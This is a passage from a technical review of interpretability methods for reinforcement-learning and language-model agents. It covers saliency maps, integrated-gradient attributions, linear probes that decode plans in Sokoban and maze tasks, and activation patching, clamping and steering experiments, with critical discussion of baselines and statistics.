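Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps and found 46 claims based on them in 11 of the 90 papers they reviewed. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, but only three had further experimental evidence, which in one case was just maps from more runs of the game. They considered some claims untestable, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

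They recommend stating each claim in three parts: an object is salient, so the agent has learned to represent something, and this leads to a certain behaviour. From such a claim, one can predict what should happen when the game changes. They changed the games using ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games whose state experimenters can set directly. Pictures made this way follow the game's own drawing rules, unlike blurred ones. They trained agents without memory on Breakout and Amidar, and drew saliency maps by using gradients, by blurring and by hiding whole objects.

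The claim about Breakout was that the agent had learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and aim the ball at it. The area around the tunnel was highly salient, and if the tunnel caused this, the area around it should have stayed salient wherever the tunnel was. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways. The saliency weakened when they moved the tunnel left and strengthened when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle left along with the bricks didn't restore the pattern, and neither did mirroring the scene. The agent therefore had no general response to tunnels. The experiment measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at a tunnel in the usual place.

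Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as salient as the player, so perhaps the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number just as often, froze it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. Across 50 runs of each change, the agent's total reward differed from normal for all four, usually because the agent died early. The resets and random numbers did the most damage. Yet the saliency of the score stayed close to normal over the game. With the object-hiding method, changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but gave almost no indication of which changes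 would do harm.

The third claim was that the agent identified nearby enemies in order to avoid them. Enemies near the player had looked more salient to the researchers. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between distance and object saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the experimenters moved the enemies nearer or farther away, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.04. With the blurring method, all five correlations were negative in the recorded frames, from −0.19 to −0.32, as the claim predicts, but they ranged from −0.13 to 0.13 after the experimenters moved the enemies. In ordinary play, distance seems to have varied along with something else that affected saliency, such as where on the board the encounters took place.

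Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but can't explain it by themselves. Their experiments support this, but they cover only two games and one training algorithm.

### Good news and bad news in CoinRun

In 2020, a team of researchers combined visual evidence with a test on the network itself, using a CoinRun agent without memory that failed only about 1 in 200 levels. They asked how the activations of a hidden layer affected the outputs, which could be the policy's action scores or the value estimate, and concentrated on the latter. If $A(x)$ is the layer's activations for screen $x$ and $F$ is the rest of the network, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$, the attribution of the value estimate to the layer is

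$$\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha \ \odot A(x)$$

Integrated gradients raises all of a layer's activations together from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each one contributes to the change in the output. The attributions sum to $V(x) - F(0)$, the value estimate minus what it would be with the layer set to zero. If those two values are 0.9 and 0.6, the attributions sum to 0.3, perhaps from 0.4 for a coin and −0.1 for a buzzsaw. Unlike blur saliency, attributions have a sign, and "Understanding RL Vision" calls positive ones "good news" and negative ones "bad news".

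They then grouped the layer's channels into a few features with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates data as a sum of a small number of non-negative parts. To see what each feature responded to, they collected the patches of screen that activated it most. In the third of the five convolutional layers, they found features for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, the edges of boxes and the ends of platforms, among others. Overlaying these features on the screen explained some odd changes in the value estimate. It once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature. Another time, it fell from 94% to 85% when the crouching agent activated the buzzsaw feature.

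The team checked their labels by editing the weights of the next layer so that it ignored one feature, then testing each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. If the label was right, the agent should start colliding with the object it named and otherwise play as before.

| Levels failed because of | Original agent | Blind to buzzsaws | Blind to enemies moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaws | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
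| Enemies moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemies moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Other or several causes | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

The edits had the effects expected from the labels. The rise in collisions with enemies moving right is less surprising than it looks, because enemies can turn round. But the edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the original agent failed 32.2% of levels because of them, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the pictures did not show.

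Most features were interpretable only when the agent had trained on many different levels. The team trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged how many of each agent's features were interpretable. Their ratings averaged 20% with 100 training levels, 14% with 1,000, 68% with 10,000 and 84% with 100,000. Over the same range, success on new levels rose from about 63% to 99%. The team argues that an agent trained on few levels can memorise them, so it doesn't need a general coin detector. With 100 levels, the agent's value estimate rose very smoothly, which suggests it had memorised how long each level took. Its features also responded to irrelevant background objects.

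The judgements were subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on. The team described the general hypothesis as highly unproven. If it is right, the pictures will be hardest to read for agents that have merely memorised their training levels.

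### Saliency work since 2025

In a survey that stops at 2024, Saulières found that most methods for identifying the features behind an agent's decision still use saliency maps, which only work for agents that take images as input. Of the 238 papers he counted on explaining reinforcement learning, only 55 compared their method with another, and only 55 tested it on users.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, responded directly to the criticism by Atrey and colleagues. They added up the saliency inside each object and averaged it over a fixed set of 50 screens, so that they could compare agents numerically instead of interpreting individual maps by eye. Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output among the neurons of the layer below according to their contributions and repeats this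 down to the pixels. They checked the key results with three other methods.

In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN or the related algorithm QR-DQN, but about 20% in agents trained with the actor-critic algorithms A2C or PPO. This suggests that changing the bricks should harm the DQN and QR-DQN agents much more. The prediction held when Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

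Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. The agents' saliency fell mainly on the rewarded ball, but some fell on the unrewarded one. In 100 trials, each of 20 agents could hit either ball but not both. They mostly hit the rewarded ball but sometimes went for the other. In another version, the second ball earned a reward whenever it bounced off the paddle, and both saliency and choices shifted towards it. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences. Beylier and colleagues say that saliency alone can't establish whether the policy uses a feature, so they added the behavioural tests. They also note that summing saliency by object may hide relations such as distance and speed.

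Knowing which objects an agent receives doesn't show how it uses them, even though object lists and simplified object masks seem easier to interpret than raw pixels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports tests of several agents with these inputs on the altered Atari games in its HackAtari collection. The inputs helped mainly when the alteration was visual. When it changed how the game worked, the agents still relied on shortcuts.

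*STAR* (2026) reports a result for robots similar to the one for Amidar's score. It describes a method that changes the hidden state of a robot's control network while the network is running. The network's attention maps, which show how much weight it gives to each part of the camera image, looked much the same with and without the change. The share of attention on the object the robot was handling also stayed close to its original level. A picture of where a network gets its information can therefore fail to show a change in how it processes that information.

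### From affecting the agent to attracting it

Even a saliency map that passes all these tests shows only that an object affects the output, not whether the agent approaches or avoids it. Suppose the agent in the key game is at a fork, with logits of 0 for both left and right. A gem in the left corridor changes them to 1.1 and −1.1, which raises the probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.9. A guard in the same place changes them to −1.1 and 1.1, which lowers the probability to 0.1. Hiding either object gives the same saliency, $\tfrac{1}{2}(1.1^2 + 1.1^2) = 1.21$, because the formula squares the differences in the logits and so loses their signs.

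Signed attributions to the value estimate would distinguish the gem from the guard, but they explain the forecast of reward, not where the agent goes. The split between objects can also be arbitrary. In CoinRun, the coin and a long wall both appear at the end of the level, and together they might raise the value estimate by 2 points. As the 2020 team pointed out, the network could reach that total by assigning 1 point to each, or 3 to the coin and −1 to the wall. In the second case, the wall would have a negative attribution even though it always accompanies success.

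Low saliency on an object doesn't rule out a goal involving it either. Agents earn reward in Breakout by breaking bricks. The A2C and PPO agents that Beylier and colleagues trained scored about twice as much as the DQN agents, but had much less of their saliency on the bricks.

A better way to distinguish attraction from avoidance is to draw the vector field with and without the object, then subtract the second from the first at every square. The resulting arrows should point towards a gem that the agent wants and away from a guard. Repeating this with the object in several places shows whether the change moves with it. A landmark that the agent only uses to find its way might change arrows all over the maze without turning them towards itself.

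Attraction shows only that the object is a target. The experimenter can test whether the agent also pursues keys for their own sake by redrawing the field with the door removed.

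## Decoding targets and plans from internal states

In Sokoban, a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable long before the player runs out of moves, so a good player has to choose a route well before an observer could infer it from the moves. To look for such a route inside a network, researchers train probes to predict the same property of every square on the board and plot the predictions as a map.

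### From a probe to a map

For the agent in the key game, the question could be "From which side will the agent next enter this square?", with the possible answers up, down, left, right and never. The researcher labels each square using the rest of the episode and trains a probe to predict these labels from the internal state at the current step. The researcher then applies the probe to every square of a new maze and draws an arrow wherever the predicted answer isn't "never". If the agent is still at the start and the arrows already lead to the key, the door and the gem, the probe can predict the whole route from the agent's internal state.

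In a convolutional network, one small probe can serve every square because the channels line up with the board. If $g_{x,y}$ is the list of activations at square $(x,y)$, a linear probe gives each answer $k$ the score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g_{x,y}$$

and picks the answer with the highest score. With 32 channels and five answers, it has 160 weights to learn. A language model's activations don't line up with the board, so the probe needs either the square's coordinates as extra inputs or a separate output for each square. A fact about the whole situation, such as the current target, needs only one answer per step.

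The fact chosen for decoding limits what we can conclude from a good score. The agent's future moves reveal more about the agent than the gem's location does, but they may be easy to predict even if the agent has no plan.

Accuracy is misleading here too, because the agent never enters most squares. If it will enter 8 of 64 squares, a probe that always answers "never" is 87.5% accurate. A better measure is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (how many of the squares that got a certain answer deserved it) with recall $R$ (how many of the squares that deserved it got it):

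$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each answer. A probe that always answers "never" has an F1 of 0.93 for "never" and 0 for each direction, so its macro F1 is only 0.19.

### What a score has to beat

A probe on the raw observation measures how well the target can be predicted without the network's internal state. In the key game, the screen shows whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open, which is usually enough to tell what it will head for next. If probes on the screen and on the internal state both predict the target 95% of the time, the internal-state probe's accuracy is not evidence that the network computed a target.

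However, a probe that receives one square of the screen has no information about the rest of the maze, whereas the activations at that square do, because convolutional layers pass information between squares. Beating a one-square baseline may therefore show only that information has spread. An untrained network with the same architecture also spreads information, so it makes a good second baseline. If a probe works much better on the trained network than on the untrained one, the improvement must come from training.

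Shuffling the labels tests the probe and the recording instead of the network. The researcher gives each episode the labels of another one, retrains the probe, and repeats this many times to see what scores arise by chance. It is important to shuffle whole episodes rather than single steps. Suppose a probe has to tell whether the gem is in the left or right half of the maze, and the test set has 20 episodes of 500 steps each. The gem doesn't move during an episode and the probe's answer may hardly change, so the 10,000 steps may amount to only about 20 independent answers. In that case, shuffling whole episodes produces scores around 50% with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and a real score of 60% is unremarkable. Shuffling single steps gives a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, which makes the same 60% look overwhelming.

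### A toy agent whose goal probes added nothing

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a write-up of preliminary research, shows why the raw observation matters. The agent was a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with about 5 million weights. It played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft that rewards achievements such as making tools. Many achievements depend on others, so we might expect the agent to keep track of what it is working towards.

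Linear probes accurately predicted the agent's next achievement, the next items it would gather and craft, and the next square it would interact with. But probes on the raw observation did about as well, since the surroundings and inventory often make the best next action obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals. The author concluded that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals.

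That conclusion goes a little further than the probe scores support. If the observation already predicts the next achievement almost perfectly, a probe on the internal state can't do much better, whether or not that state contains a goal variable. A network could compute "get wood" from the screen, store it and act on it, and the two probes would still score about the same. The informative steps are those where the observation is ambiguous. This agent also received past observations, so it could in principle have pursued different things in situations that looked the same.

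The same study had more success with the weights. The author fine-tuned copies of the agent on new rewards, such as killing cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to match the fine-tuned copy. The author thinks the transplants probably strengthened existing reflexes rather than redirecting a general planning ability. If so, the agent resembles the one with three reflexes in the key game, and the search for a stored goal was bound to fail.

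### Arrows on the Sokoban board

The evidence for stored plans is much stronger in Sokoban. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found a representation that predicted a recurrent agent's actions about 50 steps ahead and affected what it did. At the start of a level, the agent sometimes paced in cycles, which gave it extra time to compute.

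Bush and colleagues asked whether such an agent plans. By their definition, a planning agent has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. For each square, their probes predicted the next box push and the side from which the agent will next step onto the square. Both sets of probes had far higher macro F1 scores than probes on the raw observation.

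They also compared probes that received only the activations at one square with probes that received a 3 by 3 patch. The larger patch helped the observation probes considerably but hardly improved the others. The network therefore seems to store each square's part of the plan at that square.

The arrows on the resulting maps tend to form connected paths from boxes to targets, although some paths have gaps. The 160-weight probe classifies each square separately, so it can't adjust one arrow to fit the next. Any coordination between arrows must come from the agent's network.

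Maps drawn after each tick (one pass through the recurrent layers) show the plan growing. Paths extend forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In some examples, an obvious route appears first and a longer one replaces it when the first turns out to be blocked. In others, the agent changes which box it plans to push to which target. These examples were selected, and Bush and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as qualitative.

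They measured the growth by making the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The macro F1 rose over these ticks, so the decoded plan increasingly matched what the agent later did. The time information needs to spread across the board can't alone explain the improvements during the later steps. Each pass through a layer carries information only about one square further, but the agent makes nine passes per step, enough to cross an 8 by 8 board.

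To find out when this ability appeared, Bush and colleagues trained probes on copies of the agent saved after every million steps of early training. The probes' scores rose along with the number of extra puzzles the agent could solve when given time to think. This comparison partly replaces an untrained baseline, because all the copies have the same architecture.

### Steering with the probes' own vectors

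A plan that the agent ignores could produce the same maps. Bush and colleagues therefore tried to change the plan by adding a probe's vector for some answer $k$ to the memory at a chosen square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, and counted a trial as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar magnitude. The table gives the success rates.

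| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked much better than the random ones, but the random ones did surprisingly well. For the agent's path in the third layer, the five random sets had an average success rate of 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points between sets, so at least one set must have succeeded in about two-thirds of the levels or more. The random vectors probably worked because any strong disturbance along the short path can spoil that plan, leaving only the long path. The clearest evidence therefore comes from the box's route in the third layer, where the probe vectors usually worked and the random ones almost never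 did.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether a group of AI research agents could reproduce these findings. They gave the group a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms plans, but withheld the original paper's answers. The group recovered 75.8% of the original findings on average. It did better on the probing results than on the interventions, and did not find that the Sokoban agent searches from both ends. This suggests that the probing results are fairly easy to reproduce. The replication is not fully independent, because Chung co-wrote both papers and the first may have been in the language models' training data.

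### Plans that need no probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that much of the plan is visible without a probe. They studied a separately trained agent with the same basic design and inspected all 96 channels of its three recurrent layers by hand. In some channels, a high activation at a square means that a box there will move right. Others represent moves in other directions, or moves by the agent. They counted 59 of these channels, which they call path channels. Most of the other 37 record the immediate next move or the locations of objects, or have no clear meaning.

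To test the labels, they erased what a channel had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current screen. Doing this to all the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels. Part of this difference could come from erasing more channels, so they repeated the test with random sets of 37 path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%.

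They also compared how well these channels and the earlier probes could control the agent. They counted an intervention as successful if it made the agent take a chosen alternative action.

| What the intervention changed | Using channels | Using probe vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Planned box movements | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Planned agent movements | 53.2% | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes found a representation that predicts behaviour but doesn't cause it. This seems too strong for box movements, where the two methods came close. But a probe could fail in this way if one channel determines the next move and another copies the first. The probe can split its weight equally between them and still predict perfectly, but half of any change along its vector will go into a channel that doesn't affect the move.

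The weights also help explain how the plans grow. Some convolutional filters extend a path by one square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two directions compete at the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues found the main parts of this mechanism in four other trained networks.

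Sometimes the agent plans to push two boxes through the same square in different directions. It stores the second push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after completing the first. A map with one arrow per square, like those of Bush and colleagues, shows only the next push through that square.

### A maze decoded from a language model

Arghal and colleagues tried to recover a whole grid from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B. Their probe took the internal state at one token and the coordinates of a square, and classified the square as agent, goal, wall, open floor or outside the grid. The best probes were small neural networks with a hidden layer of 1,024 units. They were about 70% accurate across grid sizes. On 11 by 11 grids they were 75.7% accurate, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe.

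The probe can show how much of the grid the model has carried over to the last tokens before it starts reasoning. A probe on the raw observation would be no use here, because the prompt contains the whole grid. A comparison with an untrained copy of the model would help, but the paper doesn't report one.

Arghal and colleagues took the linear probe's poor score as a sign that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. However, a linear probe with these inputs could hardly have succeeded. For an internal state $h$ and a square $(x,y)$, it can only express the odds of "goal" against "open floor" as

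$$\log \frac{P(\text{goal})}{P(\text{open})} = u \cdot h + ax + by + c$$

Moving from one square to another changes the probe's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the agent's internal state $h$. If the probe gives higher scores to squares on the right in one maze, it does so in every maze, even if $h$ contains the goal's exact coordinates.

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used a linear probe with a separate set of outputs for each square. On the same language model, this probe correctly labelled 96.3% of squares as free, blocked or not yet seen, compared with about 61% for always guessing each square's most common label. The result isn't directly comparable with the 39.1%, because the grids were only 5 by 5 and the prompts had a different format, but it suggests that the lower score was at least partly due to the design of the linear probe.

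The probe of Arghal and colleagues recognised the goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but it also labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal, so recall was high and precision was low. They concluded that the model represents the goal's approximate location. Their training method probably exaggerates the imprecision, because they repeated examples of rare classes until these were as common as open floor.

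For example, if the internal state narrows down a single goal on an 11 by 11 grid to a 3 by 3 patch, each square in the patch has a one in nine chance of being the goal. A probe trained on the natural frequencies would label all nine "open", giving zero recall for goals. After rebalancing, being in the patch is strong evidence for "goal", because the goal is always in it but only 8 of the other 120 squares are. The probe then labels all nine as the goal, with 100% recall and 11% precision. When Arghal and colleagues kept only the most probable square, it was on average less than two moves from the true goal, even on 15 by 15 grids.

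Arghal and colleagues suggest that the map's accuracy falls from 75% to 60% after reasoning because the model reorganises its internal state to focus on choosing an action. The model may not have lost the map, though, since it can still look back at the grid in the prompt. Their next-move probe also seems to have missed much of the information about the model's choice. They note that the model is almost certain of its action by the time it has finished reasoning, but the probe predicted that action only 66.5% of the time.

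### Does the agent act on the decoded map?

If the model acts on a faulty map, some of its mistakes should make sense on that map. Arghal and colleagues computed the shortest routes on each decoded grid and found that 82.5% of the model's actions followed one, averaged over grid sizes, compared with about 87% for the true grid. The decoded map was therefore the worse predictor of the model's actions, though the paper calls them broadly consistent with the model's beliefs.

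The model's mistakes are more informative. On average, 57.9% of the actions that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded one. Some of this agreement must be accidental, because there are only four moves and two of them are often equally good. Checking the same actions against a map decoded from a different maze would show how much. Allowing for several possible positions of the agent and goal also improved agreement, but it makes more moves count as correct, so that result needs a comparison with randomly chosen nearby squares.

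Arghal and colleagues also tried patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They moved the agent or the goal so that the best action changed, then patched a single layer from one version into the other. This didn't change the model's action in any of 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once always changed it, but doing so for all the tokens that describe the grid is close to giving the model a different prompt. The decoded map may therefore be a usable summary of what the model has read, but there is little evidence that the model uses it to choose its moves.

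### Could the probe be doing the planning?

A probe that is a large enough network can learn to solve mazes, so it could work out the route itself if the agent's internal state contains the positions of the walls, the agent and the goal. Its predictions would then match the agent's moves whenever the agent chose well, even if the agent never planned more than one step ahead.

The Sokoban probes are too small for this, but small probes can miss plans that the network stores in a more complicated form. Arghal and colleagues used a larger decoder, a transformer that predicts the next ten moves from three tokens, and took two precautions.

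The decoder predicted all ten moves at once, so no prediction could depend on an earlier one. Many decoders predict one move at a time and use each prediction as an input to the next. Such a decoder could read only "right" from the internal state and then add "right, right, up" because routes often continue that way.

The other precaution was to vary the decoder's size. If the decoder were solving the maze itself, more layers should help. The two-layer version generally did best, and four layers brought no consistent improvement. This is some evidence that the decoder wasn't solving the maze, but the training set had only 3,000 routes, and a larger decoder can also do worse because it overfits. A more convincing test would be to train the same decoder on the grid and see how well it navigates.

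One-shot decoding also leaves an easy shortcut, because routes contain straight stretches. The probe's 7.3% success rate for five moves is far above random guessing. But if the agent repeated its previous move 65% of the time, a decoder that predicted the first move with the probe's 41.5% accuracy and simply repeated it four times would be right in

$$0.415 \times 0.65^4 \approx 7.4\%$$

of cases. The 65% is an invented figure, but it shows that the result may not require a five-move plan. Scoring the decoder only on routes that turn within the first five moves would remove the shortcut.

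### Is the useless key a second goal?

The same model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs on grids without a door. Under the definition of a pursued goal, this is weak evidence of a second goal, because the model left the key alone in the other 83% even though picking it up would have taken little effort. The model still reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs.

The key may not have been a separate goal, even when the model fetched it. Arghal and colleagues suspect an association from training, but their prompt offers a simpler explanation. It described the rules for keys and doors at length and emphasized that the agent must have the key before it can open the door. The model might have failed to account for the absence of a door in this grid, or picked up the key in case it was needed. In either case, the key would have been a means of reaching the goal square.

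The experimenters could separate these explanations by leaving the rules about keys out of the prompt. If the model then stops picking up the key, the instructions were responsible. The experimenters could also train a probe to detect doors and check whether it gives a positive result more often on runs where the model goes for the key. If the model still makes detours without the instructions and doesn't seem to represent a door, it becomes more likely that keys themselves attract it.

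### Decoded values and actual choices

A decoded map of a maze says nothing about what the agent prefers. To get closer to preferences, Luo and colleagues decoded how good each move was. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen models on 5 by 5 grids with hidden obstacles. The agent could see only the four squares next to it, but the prompt listed everything it had found so far. The value of move $a$ in situation $s$ was

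$$V(s,a) = -d(s_a, \text{goal})$$

where $s_a$ is the square the move leads to and $d$ is the length of the shortest route from there, treating unseen squares as free. A linear probe estimated the values of all four moves from the last token of the prompt. The researchers then compared its favourite move with the one the model chose, counting a move as right if it had the highest value.

| Model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
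|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

In 34% to 58% of situations, the probe could read the best move from the internal state, but the model chose a worse one. The probe also worked where a known obstacle forced a detour, so it hadn't simply learned to prefer squares closer to the goal in a straight line. For GPT-OSS-20B, some of the gap between the decoded and chosen moves could arise during the short reasoning between the probed token and the action. The Qwen models have no separate reasoning mode, but they show the gap too. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap on a simulated shopping site.

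The smaller Qwen model made the move with the highest decoded value in at most about 40% of situations, so treating those values as its preferences would usually predict the wrong move. The probe was trained to reproduce the researchers' measure of what is good, regardless of the model's goal. An agent whose only goal was to collect keys could still encode the distance to the gem, and a probe would decode it.

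Pushing activations along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues had more success with a different direction. They recorded how the internal state changed when they marked a single square as blocked instead of free, and learned which of these changes accompanied changes in the decoded values. Applying those changes to the activations during play raised the smaller Qwen model's success rate from 14% to 30% on 100 mazes. The other two models improved by 6 and 9 percentage points. Some of the gain may not come from the changed activations, because the controller also replaced moves into known obstacles with the valid move the probe scored highest.

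This weakens one of the arguments about the Craftax agent. Adding probe vectors didn't redirect the agent, but a probe's vector can fail to change behaviour even when related information in the network does affect it.

An agent can also have a preference without a decodable value for it. The Sokoban agent loses 0.1 points per step in training and generally prefers short routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that its path channels don't represent a route's length. Paths grow by a few squares per tick, so a short one usually connects a box to a target first and suppresses the alternatives.

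A researcher can test whether an agent uses a decoded value by looking at the steps where that value is wrong, because when it is right, an agent following it acts the same as one following the true distances. If the agent makes the mistake that the decoded value implies more often than expected from a probe error in a similar maze, the value probably affects its choice. With GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was wrong in only about 0.3% of situations, so Luo and colleagues would have needed much harder mazes to run this test.

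## Testing an interpretation by changing the internal state

A plot can suggest what an activation does. To test that interpretation, a researcher changes the activation partway through the computation, lets the rest of the network run as usual and observes how the agent behaves. The test is only worth running if some outcome would count against the interpretation, so the researcher should use the interpretation to predict the agent's behaviour before making the change.

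### Patching, clamping and steering

Suppose the agent in the key game is at a fork, the door is already open, and the gem is down the right-hand corridor. A researcher has looked at a plot and thinks that one channel carries the gem's location to the later layers.

Patching, or resampling, replaces the channel's activations with those from another run. The researcher moves the gem to the left-hand corridor, records the channel, and copies the recording into the original run, where the gem is still on the right. If the interpretation is correct, the agent should go left. If it keeps going right, that counts against the interpretation. The control is a recording from a different maze with the gem in the same place on the right. Copying this recording also changes many activations, but the agent should still go right. If it goes left here too, the edit is only disturbing the network.

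Clamping sets activations to a constant, often zero. If the interpretation is right, an agent with the channel clamped should stop heading for the gem but otherwise move around normally. The interpretation is doubtful if the agent still finds the gem as often as before or starts walking into walls. As a control, the researcher clamps other channels whose activations vary about as much. If a channel's activations are usually around −12, setting them to zero is a large change, and setting them to the channel's average would be a smaller one.

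Steering adds a fixed vector to the internal state, as Bush and colleagues did with their probes' vectors. Researchers often first multiply the vector by a number called the steering strength. A common vector is the average internal state with the gem on the left minus the average with the gem on the right. Adding it should send the agent left, and subtracting it when the gem is on the left should send the agent right. An agent that turns left in both cases contradicts the interpretation. The usual control is a random vector of the same length, but this is a weak control because, in a layer with $n$ activations, a random vector of length $L$ typically extends only about $L/\sqrt{n}$ along any given direction, which is 4% of its length for 512 activations. The difference vector for an unrelated fact, such as the position of the key, is a stricter control.

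An agent without memory recomputes its internal state from the screen at every step, so the researcher has to repeat the edit each time.

### From a trace to a test in Heist

A master's student at the University of Cape Town used clamping and steering on an agent trained on Heist, the Procgen game that the key game is based on. A full level has a blue, a green and a red key, and the agent must collect them in that order to reach the gem. The agent had five convolutional layers and no memory. It trained for about 800 million steps and got an average reward of 9.99 out of 10.

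The agent doesn't choose its next target by efficiency alone. In mazes without locks, where it could walk straight to the gem, it still fetched the blue key first about 93% of the time.

The first plots came from a T-shaped maze. The agent walked through it once, and at every step the student swapped the object at the end of one arm so that the network also processed the scene with each of the other three objects. Each trace showed the average activation of one channel. The same channels were active for all four objects, but at different levels, so the traces ran roughly parallel, with an average correlation of 0.956 in the layer conv3a and 0.931 in the later layer conv4a. Mini and colleagues had found channels devoted to the cheese in their maze agent, whereas this network seemed to use shared channels and to distinguish the objects by how active those channels were.

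The correlations are less impressive than they look, because a correlation ignores constant differences (the traces 1, 2, 3 and 11, 12, 13 have a correlation of 1) and the maze and the agent's route were identical in all four versions. An untrained network would probably produce similar traces. The gaps between the traces show that the network distinguishes the objects, but any network that responds to colour would do that.

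Traces over whole episodes were more informative. In the six channels that varied most, the average activation jumped whenever the agent collected something. In one channel of conv4a, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. A map of this channel over the maze showed strongly negative activation in the areas the agent still had to visit. In each area, the activation rose to nearly zero once the agent had collected the object there.

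The student described the negative values both as marking places worth visiting and as suppressing later targets, an effect that lifts as the agent completes earlier ones. The plots fit both descriptions, but the activations could also change simply because a key disappears from the maze when the agent collects it.

Clamping the negative values in one corridor to zero should make the agent avoid that corridor if those values mark places worth visiting, but attract the agent if they suppress a target. The student tested this in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one object in each arm. The agent avoided the clamped arms, and when three were clamped it went to the fourth. It switched to an unclamped region in every test. This supports the view that negative values mark places worth visiting rather than suppress targets.

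When the student shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent still avoided the clamped arms, whatever was in them, so the signal concerns places more than particular objects. Clamping 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to cause this, and leaving out one of them could lower the success rate by up to 25%. But setting part of a layer to zero might also erase the network's information about the corridor itself, and an agent that can't detect a corridor will go elsewhere. Clamping random sets of 13 channels in the same place would help rule this out.

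### One number that changes the target

The student also tried steering the agent by adding the same number to every activation in a layer, which worked much better than using the vectors for particular objects. The table shows how often the agent collected each object first in the cross-shaped maze.

| Layer | Number added | First object collected |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
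| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |
| conv1a | Best value found | Gem, 50% |

The student uses the traces to explain the switch to green. Activations rise during an episode, so raising them artificially imitates a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. If this is right, larger positive offsets should lead to the red key and then the gem. Negative offsets should leave the agent going for the blue key, because activations are already at their lowest at the start.

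The result at −5.8 contradicts that last prediction. The student suggests that the red key is hard to steer towards because the agent always collected it last in training. That might explain why the rate is only 52%, but not why a negative offset produces it. The student adds that there may be some kind of wraparound effect, and concedes that it is hard to predict which offset will lead to which object.

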